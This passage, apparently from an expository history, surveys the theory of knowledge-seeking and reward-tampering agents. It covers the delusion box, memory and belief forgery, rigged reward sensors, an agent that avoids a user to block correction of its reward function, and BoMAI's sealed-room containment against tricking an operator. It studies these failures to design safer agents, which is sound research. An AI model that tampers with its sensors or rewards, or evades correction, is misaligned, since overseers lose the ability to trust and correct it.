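| Toss a coin that is either fair or two-headed, for the first time | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |

The last row is the coin from the earlier calculation of information gain. Its entropy is partly due to the agent's ignorance of which coin it has and partly due to the randomness of a fair coin. Entropy always splits in this way:

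$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Ent}(\rho)}_{\text{surprise}}=\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\rho)}_{\text{information gain}}+\underbrace{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the world, $w_\nu$ is the probability the agent currently gives it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew that $\nu$ was true. In a deterministic world no uncertainty would remain, so the last term is zero and surprise equals information. The 2011 agent therefore does seek knowledge in deterministic worlds.

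In a random world, the last term can dominate. With one coin and one door, an entropy-seeking agent planning ten moves ahead is indifferent between tossing the coin ten times and opening the door then tossing nine times, because both yield 10 bits. If it can toss two coins at once, ten double tosses yield 20 bits, while opening the door and making nine double tosses yields only 19, so the agent will never open the door, however long it lives. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes the problem as noise distracting the agent from telling environments apart.

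Leike and Hutter found another failure, which can occur even without noisy observations if the world may stop responding. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions and has two equally likely hypotheses. The first action has only a 0.1 probability of producing an observation, but that observation would be 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, so it would show which hypothesis is true. The second action has a 0.5 probability of producing an observation, which would be 0 under both hypotheses.

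The entropy formula gives the first action $-2\times 0.05\log_2 0.05$, or about 0.432, and the second $-0.5\log_2 0.5$, or 0.5. The agent therefore takes the second action and learns nothing about which hypothesis is true, because the formula counts the chance of silence as information. The solution is to normalize the probabilities, or rescale them to add up to 1. The first action then scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. Normalizing does not help with the two coins, though, because their probabilities already add up to 1.

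### The information-seeking agent

Orseau et al., who are Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, removed the noise term from the agent's goal. Their agent, the KL-KSA, is an information-seeking agent. In the same simplified notation as before, the value of a plan is

$$V_I(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_o \nu(o\mid h)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(o\mid h)}{\rho(o\mid h)}$$

The fraction divides the probability that a hypothesis gives an observation by the probability that the agent as a whole gives it. For the known coin, both probabilities are 1/2, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At the door, the true hypothesis gives what the agent will see a probability of 1, while the agent gives it 1/2, so the fraction is 2 and $\log_2 2$ is 1. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is also the factor by which the observation would multiply the probability of the hypothesis. So this is the information gain that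 Storck and colleagues had used as a reward and that Sun and colleagues had used for planning. Orseau et al. extend it to every computable world, random or not.

Telling noise from information is harder when the agent does not know the odds. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the agent starts out considering every bias equally likely. The first tosses are informative, but the first thousand together yield only a little over 4 bits of information, and the second thousand add about half a bit. An entropy-seeking agent would count about 726 bits for the first thousand. The information-seeking agent values the tosses less as it learns the odds, and it looks elsewhere once it expects to learn more from something else. Orseau expected this kind of behavior when he spoke to Muehlhauser shortly before the paper came out. He called the new agent "not a monomaniac agent" and thought it would leave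 a source of information for a while, explore the rest of the world and come back later.

Orseau et al. prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI generally learns only the value of its own way of acting, so a delivery robot running AIXI may know its usual route perfectly and never find out about a street it always passes. The information-seeking agent has a reason to visit that street if its hypotheses make different predictions about it. When no plan would give the agent more information, the hypotheses that still carry weight must make the same predictions about every plan, including those it never carried out.

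This result offers less safety than it can seem to. An agent can sometimes learn what an action would do without taking it. For example, testing a drop of a chemical may show what a tankful would do. But if no other evidence settles the question, the agent can find out only by taking the action, and the formula values that action only by how many bits of information it provides.

The agent's prior also limits how much it can expect to learn. Its total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of its starting beliefs, because it cannot expect to resolve more uncertainty than it has. If it has infinitely many hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that entropy is exactly 2 bits, so it expects to learn at most 2 bits over its lifetime. Its expected gains must therefore dwindle, which helps prove that its behavior settles down.

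Solomonoff's weights fall off so slowly that their entropy is infinite. An agent that used them and added up its information gains over an endless future could find that many plans had infinite value, leaving it no way to choose between them. To avoid this, it needs either weights that fall faster for long programs or a last step after which it stops counting. A last step works because a finite number of observations can carry only a finite number of bits. Orseau et al. define their agent for any prior over a countable set of hypotheses, but concentrate on one based on Solomonoff's. Leike and Hutter give the agent a last step.

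Orseau et al. also show that the agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Once trapped, it can learn nothing more, so entering a known trap would only forfeit what it could have learned elsewhere. An agent that merely suspects a trap may still risk it. Suppose a lever is equally likely to be harmless or to lock the agent away permanently, and 5 bits are available elsewhere. Pulling the lever first yields 1 bit about the lever and an even chance of getting the other 5, for an expected total of 3.5 bits. Pulling it last yields all 6, so the agent pulls the lever only after learning everything else.

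Such caution protects only the agent's own options. An action that ruins a town is not a trap in this sense if the agent can still learn afterwards. The agent may have a reason to spare the town while there is still something to learn from it, but that reason weakens as the agent learns more about the town.

Orseau et al. tested the agent in a number of toy worlds, where it behaved as they expected.

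### The delusion box again

The information-seeking agent also has a better defence against the delusion box. The argument for this applies the data-processing inequality, a textbook theorem of information theory, to the 2013 formula. It does not come from Orseau et al.

Let $W$ be whatever the agent wants to know about the world, $O$ the observation that the inner environment returns, and $f(O)$ what the agent sees after the box has applied a known program $f$. Write $I(W;O)$ for the information that $O$ is expected to provide about $W$. Anyone who has $O$ can work out $f(O)$, so having both is no better than having $O$ alone:

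$$I(W;O)=I(W;\,O,f(O))=I(W;f(O))+I(W;O\mid f(O))$$

The last term is what $O$ could still teach an agent that had already seen $f(O)$. It cannot be negative, so

$$I(W;f(O))\le I(W;O).$$

If four hypotheses are equally likely and each predicts a different camera image, the raw image provides 2 bits of information about which one is true. A box that merges the images into two pairs reduces this to 1 bit, and a box that always shows the same picture reduces it to zero.

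The same holds for entire plans, because the agent can leave the box off and calculate what it would have shown, as the 2011 agent could. The inequality improves on the 2011 work by also covering boxes that add genuine randomness, provided that the randomness does not depend on $W$. The 2011 agent seeks out a box of uniform noise, but the same box gives the 2013 agent no information about the world, so Hibbard's objection about random observations does not apply to the new design.

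However, the inequality permits a tie, so an agent that wants to know only one thing has no reason to avoid a box that spoils its information about everything else.

The derivation also requires the agent to understand its box. Otherwise, the agent can gain information by studying the box. Suppose it knows the room in front of its camera perfectly, but does not know which of 1,024 equally likely programs is running in the box. It will look through the box, because it can learn up to 10 bits there and has nothing left to learn about the room. Ten bits would not occupy it for long, but a device with billions of bits of unknown internal structure might occupy it for its whole life. Whether that counts as self-delusion depends partly on how the term is defined, since the agent's beliefs about the device would be true. But it would have stopped learning about anything else, which was the original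 worry about the box.

Real tampering also breaks the rule that the inner environment never receives the program. People who see a robot cover its camera will react, and their reaction is information. A knowledge-seeker might therefore tamper with its camera to learn how the people watching respond.

### Tampering with memory

The work described so far assumes that the agent changes its beliefs only when an observation arrives, and does so by Bayes' rule. In *Memory issues of intelligent agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment read and rewrite the agent's record of its past. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice such changes. He compared them to human amnesia, which a robot might also suffer after a collision, and said that hiding the memory could only delay someone determined to break into it.

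He also mentioned a less obvious consequence, that exposing an agent's memory can make every deterministic policy suboptimal. When the memory is protected, some deterministic policy is always optimal, as AIXI's is. Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, but loses its memory in between and cannot tell the junctions apart. A deterministic rule makes it turn the same way twice, so it always fails. If it tosses a coin at each junction, it succeeds a quarter of the time.

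A knowledge-seeking agent is scored on its own beliefs, so it might raise its score by tampering with them. On his website, Aslanides defines the information-seeking agent's utility as the entropy of its beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards, which on average equals the information gain. If the agent can write to the memory that holds its beliefs, it could mark one of 100 equally likely hypotheses as certain and reduce the entropy by 6.6 bits without observing anything. It could also wipe its memory between two steps and learn the same facts again, gaining the same bits each time. Either would be wireheading, just as it would be for a reward-seeking agent to take control of its reward signal.

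Whether a knowledge-seeking agent would want to tamper with its own records depends on how it evaluates its plans. If it uses its present beliefs to work out what it would really learn, it gains nothing by forging certainty and loses knowledge by wiping its memory. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent has no incentive to rewrite its own goal under a similar condition. If the agent instead predicts its future score and maximizes that number, it will favor the forgery. The data-processing inequality does not distinguish between these designs, because it applies to observations and the forgery needs none. Orseau's remark that knowledge cannot be faked therefore holds for an agent that can manipulate its environment but cannot reach its own records. Aslanides adds a similar condition when he says that such agents care about the world itself "in principle, and absent any self-delusions".

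### What it would take to compute

Both knowledge-seekers need unlimited computing power, but some ideal agents are further from being computable than others. Leike and Hutter consider a theoretical agent useless if no ordinary computer can approximate it, so they require it to be at least limit-computable, as Hutter had said AIXI was.

They prove that, for agents that plan up to a last step, both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent meet this standard if their choices only have to be within a small margin of the best. Replacing reward with knowledge therefore does not make the ideal harder to compute by this standard. Always finding the exact best action may be harder. If two actions have nearly equal values, a computation's estimates can keep switching which one ranks higher, and no amount of waiting shows whether one is slightly better or they are tied. Leike and Hutter's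 upper bound for that problem is one level higher, where a machine would need some form of halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They expect nobody can improve the bound, but leave the question open.

Leike and Hutter studied knowledge-seekers to fix AIXI's poor exploration. Lattimore, one of the three designers of the 2013 agent, had already combined the two designs in an agent called BayesExp. At each step, BayesExp calculates how much information it can expect to gain from the best information-seeking plan. If that exceeds a threshold, it follows the plan for a while. Otherwise it takes one step toward the highest expected reward, as AIXI would, and then checks again. The threshold falls over time, so BayesExp never stops exploring for good, but it spends a shrinking share of its time on exploration. With suitable ways of discounting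 future reward, it meets the weaker standard of asymptotic optimality, which AIXI fails to meet, in every computable random world. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version of it.

BayesExp handles exploration well but does not solve wireheading. It plans for reward whenever it is not exploring, so Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward agent applies to it, and its bursts of exploration might help it discover the delusion box. By 2013, some of the same theorists were already using knowledge-seeking as a component of a reward maximizer.

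### Knowledge-seekers on a grid

Nobody can run these agents as defined, but scaled-down versions can run in very small worlds. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used the AIXIjs software to compare AIXI and its relatives. They knew of no other substantial experiments on this family of agents except the earlier AIXI approximation by Veness and colleagues.

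Aslanides and colleagues' standard world is a simple maze on a 10-by-10 grid of empty tiles and walls. The agent starts in the top left corner and can stay where it is or move in four directions. It sees only whether each neighboring tile is a wall. One tile is a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75. The agent loses 1 for stepping onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. Before each move, it plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and scored the knowledge-seekers by the share of the grid each had visited.

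The experiments used two sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knows the whole maze except for the location of the dispenser, which leaves at most 100 hypotheses and so less than 7 bits to learn. Once it finds the dispenser, the only thing it can't predict is whether the dispenser will dispense a reward, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits at each step. The Square and Shannon agents therefore stay at the dispenser, just as a reward maximizer would, although they place no value on the reward itself. The information-seeking agent has nothing left to learn, so it has no preference between actions and wanders at random. It visits slightly more of the grid as a result, but this is little evidence that it explores better.

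The second set of hypotheses is a better test because the agent does not know the maze either and must learn about each tile separately. All three knowledge-seekers explored more than before, and the information-seeking agent beat the other two by a considerable margin. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the information-seeking agent found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen more than 90 percent of the maze by step 440. In the same series of experiments, AIXI had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150.

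The Shannon agent was also a poor fit for the planning method, which requires the highest and lowest possible scores in advance. The Shannon score has no upper limit, because an observation can always be rarer, so the programmers had to choose a limit arbitrarily. Part of the agent's poor performance may therefore come from the planner and not from its goal.

AIXIjs also has a noise tile, which gives no reward and shows random observations. There are so many possible observations that each one is less likely than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. Of the three knowledge-seeking agents, the Square and Shannon agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and continued through the maze.

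That success depends on the agent's hypotheses as much as on its goal. If all of them describe the tile as random with the same odds, a flash favors none of them and so carries no information. An agent whose hypotheses were all deterministic would treat every flash as new information. A universal agent's hypotheses cover every computable world, so the right one is among them. The curiosity-driven neural networks of the same years had no such list of hypotheses, and the noisy-TV problem reappeared in them.

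The AIXIjs experiments by Aslanides and colleagues support the claim that an information-seeking agent ignores noise. They did not test Ring and Orseau's original claim, that a knowledge-seeking agent able to falsify its own observations would choose not to. AIXIjs also includes a wireheading tile, but Aslanides and colleagues report no run in which a knowledge-seeking agent encountered it.

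## 2011 to 2022: what safety theorists used instead, and what they kept

Most theorists who accepted Ring and Orseau's diagnosis did not adopt their remedy, because people cannot assign tasks to a machine whose only goal is to learn. These theorists wanted a machine that would do its assigned work and stay out of the delusion box, so they looked for safer ways to define a goal. They kept the mathematics of information gain, which they used to decide when an agent should explore and, later, when it should let a person explore for it.

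### Scoring the model instead of the observation

Hibbard proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, and then scores the state of the world as the model represents it. He took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. While writing, he could neither see nor hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model rather than on what was in front of him, so watching a film would not change what he believed about the dogs.

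One of his worked examples amounts to a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting, and it can replace its view of the switch with anything. If it watches the switch, it knows three of every four settings and guesses the fourth, averaging 0.875, but if it always replaces its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. Replacing the view doesn't help because the score depends on the switch's actual setting.

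The randomness gives the agent its incentive to keep observing. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It would have no reason to enter or avoid the delusion box. The 2011 knowledge-seeker, by contrast, resists the box in deterministic worlds but can fail in random ones.

Hibbard's method requires designers to describe what they value before anyone knows what the agent's model will look like inside. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find things in its model that fit the descriptions of "John Smith" and "healthy". If it finds no match, it fails or keeps learning, and if it finds the wrong match, it will pursue the wrong goal even though its view of the world is accurate. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need such a description because its goal refers only to its own hypotheses.

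Scoring a model is also not enough, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a utility function that scores each state of the world by what the reward sensor reports in it. An agent with that goal would still tamper with the sensor. Their formal version of Hibbard's argument therefore requires that the utility not depend on the part of the state that records tampering.

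### Learning the goal from rewards

In the same 2011 conference volume as Ring and Orseau, Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should learn its goal. In Hibbard's summary, Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and it learns from its observations which to weight most heavily. Designers no longer have to write down the right goal, but they have to supply the pool and a rule for what counts as evidence.

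An agent that learns its goal from evidence may prefer to falsify the evidence. Everitt and Hutter studied this problem in an agent that treats reward as evidence about what people want, an approach they call value reinforcement learning. In their example, a chess program does not know which of two goals its judge has in mind:

| Possible goal | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of a lost position |
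|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid losing | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can choose either position, and it can also rig its reward sensor. It scores each possible action $a$ by the utility it expects to find once the reward has arrived:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Here $s$ is the resulting state, $r$ the reward the sensor reports and $u$ a possible utility function. $B$ holds the program's predictions about states and sensor readings, and $C$ holds its beliefs about the goal.

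With no further restriction, the program loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1. Only the second goal gives a lost position a utility of 1, so the program becomes certain that it was supposed to lose, and the plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent is always equivalent to an ordinary reward maximizer. The agent rules out every utility function inconsistent with the reported reward, so its expected utility always equals that reward.

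They fix this by restricting the agent to actions for which two predictions agree. $B$ predicts the reward the sensor will report, and $C$ predicts the reward an honest judge would give. The two must match, $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to.

The rigged loss fails the test because $B$ and $C$ differ. $B$ takes the rigged sensor into account and assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. An honest loss passes because both predictions assign probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. The value of an honest loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the program chooses the neutral position.

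The general proof takes one line. For any permitted action,

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The agent therefore cannot expect a permitted action to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. The value of the action reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which no longer contains the reported reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes corresponds to rigging the sensor.

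The method does not require a list of forbidden actions or knowledge of where the wires are. Everitt and Hutter tested it in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five real situations and four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. In most versions of the test, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

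The two sets of beliefs have to match whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this reliably. In the toy world, they derived the beliefs about the goal from two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. They expected the agent to prefer an undistorted signal, because distortion can never add information. This is the data-processing inequality, which also keeps the information-seeking agent out of the box. But their proof covers only one action followed by one reward, so the agent has no later decision that better information could improve.

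Everitt and Hutter compare four designs by whether they avoid wireheading and whether people can easily control them. They do not include the knowledge-seeker, which would do well at avoiding wireheading but would be hard to control.

### Tracing the paths to tampering

By 2021 theorists had proposed so many remedies that it was unclear which problem each one solved. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) sorted them using cause-and-effect diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. Even if such a path exists, the agent may not have that reason.

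They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with the information the program receives. The delusion box is one of their examples of false information.

They illustrate the first problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. What the agent does depends on how it plans:

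- An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current function, but plans as if its later actions will follow that function too, has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. It ends up gathering diamonds.
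- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the true goal goes straight to the user.

The second agent reasons like the self-modifying agents of 2016, which had no incentive to rewrite their own goals, but here that reasoning preserves a mistake. The fourth agent's curiosity about human preferences can be dangerous to people. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager to learn what people want might forcefully interrogate them.

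To address the second kind of tampering, the paper develops Hibbard's proposal into a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to tamper with its own predictive model. The paper leaves intrinsic objectives for future work. A knowledge-seeker's goal is intrinsic, so the paper does not settle whether such an agent would forge its own beliefs.

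All these designs need something from people that a knowledge-seeker does not:

| Design | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeker | A prior over possible worlds |
| Utility over a learned model | A description of what matters that the agent can match to parts of its model |
| Value learner | A pool of possible goals and a rule for what counts as evidence |
| Restricted value reinforcement learning | Rewards, a pool of possible goals, and beliefs about them that match the predicted rewards whenever the sensor is honest |
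| Planning by the current reward function | A reward function, and a way to correct it |

The first row is the shortest because that design leaves out what people want. The other designs need more because they try to include it, and any of them can fail if they get it wrong.

### Exploration as a hazard

An agent that works for people still has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, treats exploration as a source of accidents. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), draws on that agenda for its own survey of safe exploration. The methods it lists all limit what the agent may try. They include penalizing risk, copying an expert or asking for help, exploring in a simulator, and taking only actions that the agent can probably reverse.

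Much of the mathematical work on exploration, including Sun and colleagues' 2011 paper, avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, so the agent can recover from every mistake.

The theorists around Hutter did not make that assumption. They asked how an agent should explore if its world could be any computable world, and they used the information-seeking agent's formula in their answers.

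### Inq, an agent that explores for information

An earlier agent, BayesExp, combined AIXI with a knowledge-seeker but was only weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is strongly asymptotically optimal.

Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward. Otherwise it follows an "expedition", the plan that it expects to yield the most information over a fixed number of steps $m$. It can start an expedition now or continue one that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It follows each of these with probability

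$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. One-step expeditions get a probability of at most 1/2, and all ten-step expeditions together get at most 1/110. Inq also decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so it seldom completes a long expedition. If it committed itself to long expeditions, its expected reward would drop sharply whenever it started one.

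Cohen and colleagues assume that Inq does not plan further and further ahead as it ages. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of its behavior approaches the best possible from its current situation in every computable world, random or not. Nobody had known whether any agent could do this. As with the information-seeking agent, a prior with finite entropy makes the expected information gains shrink to zero. By then, Inq can predict the results of any course of action over a fixed number of steps.

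The theorem measures success by the reward the agent observes. If a world contains a permanently available delusion box that can show a reward of 1 forever, the best possible value in that world is 1. The theorem then guarantees that Inq will eventually use the box or find something that yields as much reward. The mathematics of knowledge-seeking thus makes an agent better at finding the shortcut that Ring and Orseau had wanted to avoid.

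### Curiosity killed the cat

The following year, Cohen and colleagues proved that agents with this guarantee are doomed in dangerous worlds. Suppose a robot on a roof can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 or step off the edge for a reward of 0. Each time it steps off, it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed, after which its reward is 0 forever. Otherwise it ends up back on the roof.

The best plan is to stay on the roof, but a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently stop stepping off. However often it has tried, some computable world matches everything it has seen so far and gives a reward of 1 forever after one more try. If the agent never tried again in that world, it would earn 0.5 forever when it could have had 1. Its optimality guarantee covers that world too, so it has to keep trying. Its chance of surviving 100 steps off the roof is about 37 percent, falling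 to about 0.004 percent for 1,000 steps.

The general theorem says that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event $E$, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps reaching recognizable situations in which some fixed plan of $k$ steps would cause it with a probability above some $\varepsilon>0$. The proof shows that the agent then carries out that plan infinitely often. The chance that $E$ has not happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

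If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the alternative is that the agent permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count this as incapacitation, because any capable agent in the real world could find a way to destroy itself. They prove a similar result for the weaker standard of optimality, but it applies only if the opportunity recurs in a lasting share of all steps.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get nearly maximal reward forever in the true world, an assumption called No Heaven. The robot on the roof satisfies it because its value never exceeds 0.5. An agent that found a way to get such reward forever could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that their conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents then known, including BayesExp and Inq.

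The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction takes. If the robot steps off with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it still steps off infinitely often, but its chance of surviving a million steps is about 87 percent. That chance falls to one half only after roughly $10^{30}$ steps. The result is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a definition of good behavior, but it predicts little about any machine with a limited working life.

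Cohen and colleagues focus on the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also covers harm to others. The event $E$ could be a library burning down or everyone in a town dying. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause $E$, then $E$ will eventually happen.

The result also makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look less like a flaw. BayesExp and Inq were designed to fix that tendency. In one example, Cohen and colleagues give a simplified version of AIXI a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the risky option at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns about 99 percent probability to that option never giving a reward. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of caution reasonable.

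AIXI's caution is not a complete answer either. In a discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why designers should not build agents that maximize expected reward, as AIXI does. One of the paper's authors replied that how much such an agent explores depends on its prior, and that almost any behavior is optimal under some prior.

### Whether this conflicts with the 2013 result on traps

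Orseau et al. showed in 2013 that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, because it could learn nothing more once inside. The 2020 theorem is consistent with this result because it concerns agents that pursue reward and must do well in every computable world, however improbable. An information-seeking agent weighs each possible world by its probability, so it can ignore a very unlikely one as long as it has better things to learn.

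Suppose an information-seeking agent stands on the same roof and assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the idea that the next step off will lead to heaven. Testing that idea would yield about 0.00002 bits, but it carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything the agent could still learn elsewhere. The test is therefore worthwhile only once the agent has less than about 0.002 bits left to learn elsewhere. Until then the agent avoids the edge, though it may eventually step off.

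The 2013 agent was cautious because it planned over its whole future. Inq uses the same formula but loses most of this protection, because it values an expedition only for the information that arrives before the expedition ends. When Inq evaluates a one-step expedition, it ignores what it could have learned afterwards, so the formula gives it no reason to avoid a trap.

### Letting a person explore

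In the same discussion, the paper's author gave their own view as "exploration isn't safe" and recommended having a trusted person explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already designed an agent on that principle, BoMAI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It works in episodes and maximizes only its reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything BoMAI might achieve outside the room comes too late to affect that reward. It should therefore have no incentive to seek power over the outside world.

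BoMAI never chooses an exploratory action itself. In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, takes over and chooses every action. At the start of each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves, if the mentor takes over. The probability that the mentor does so is

$$p=\min\{1,\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\}.$$

Cohen and colleagues took this measure of information from the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent. If $\eta$ is 0.1 per bit and the expected information gain is 3 bits, the mentor has a 30 percent chance of taking over. BoMAI uses expected information to decide whether it or the mentor acts, whereas the knowledge-seeker used it to choose its own next action.

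The theorem on limited exploration states that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]\le\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

$\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of BoMAI's initial beliefs, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the probabilities it initially gave to the mentor's true behavior and to the true world. The rule makes the expected information gain from a mentor's episode at least $p/\eta$. That episode happens with probability $p$, so BoMAI expects to learn at least $p^2/\eta$. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the sum of these amounts is finite too. Dividing by the two initial probabilities turns this bound on what BoMAI expects into a bound on what happens in the real world.

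If $\eta$ is 0.1 per bit, the entropy is 20 bits and the product of the two initial probabilities is 0.001, the bound is 2,000. The mentor then has at least a 50 percent chance of taking over in at most 8,000 episodes on average. The theorem does not show that the mentor ever stops taking over, because the squares of the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum, yet with those probabilities the mentor would still take over infinitely often.

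A second theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. A third addresses the risk that BoMAI comes to hold a dangerous belief, for example that its reward is whatever number the computer stores and that it could trick the operator into changing that number after the operator leaves the room. To reduce this risk, the design penalizes world-models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model with such a dangerous belief needs more memory than the true model does. Under that assumption, a large enough penalty can make the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on safe models as close to 1 as desired.

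The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and the theorem covers only the long run. Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons to expect good behavior before then. They also acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The 2020 paper on curiosity describes a related agent, Mentee, that needs no sealed room and plans beyond a single episode. It uses expected information gain to decide when to call on its mentor, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple world with dangers and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, so the designers must trust the mentor not to cause the disasters they fear.

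Even this purpose did not require information gain. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that considers its most probable world-models, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its beliefs, and plans for the worst case among them. To decide whether to call its mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It hands control to the mentor if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

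Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent also comes to match its mentor while calling on the mentor less and less. Their safety result is stronger. For any event in a suitably limited class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as they like, it will never be the first to cause that event. They do not need to know in advance which event to prevent. The agent gets this protection by avoiding the novelty that a knowledge-seeking agent looks for.

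## 2015 to 2020: deep reinforcement learning takes up curiosity to solve hard games

While theorists worked out how to limit exploration, engineers in deep reinforcement learning had agents that explored far too little. In this field, a neural network learns from reward which actions to take, often with only the screen image as input. By 2015 such networks played many video games well, but they failed at games in which points are rare. Engineers responded by adding a curiosity bonus to the reward. Six papers from 2016 to 2020 measured curiosity in different ways, and the choice of measure largely determines how much of the knowledge-seeker's resistance to self-delusion carries over to these agents.

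### Sparse reward

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, became the standard test. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million.

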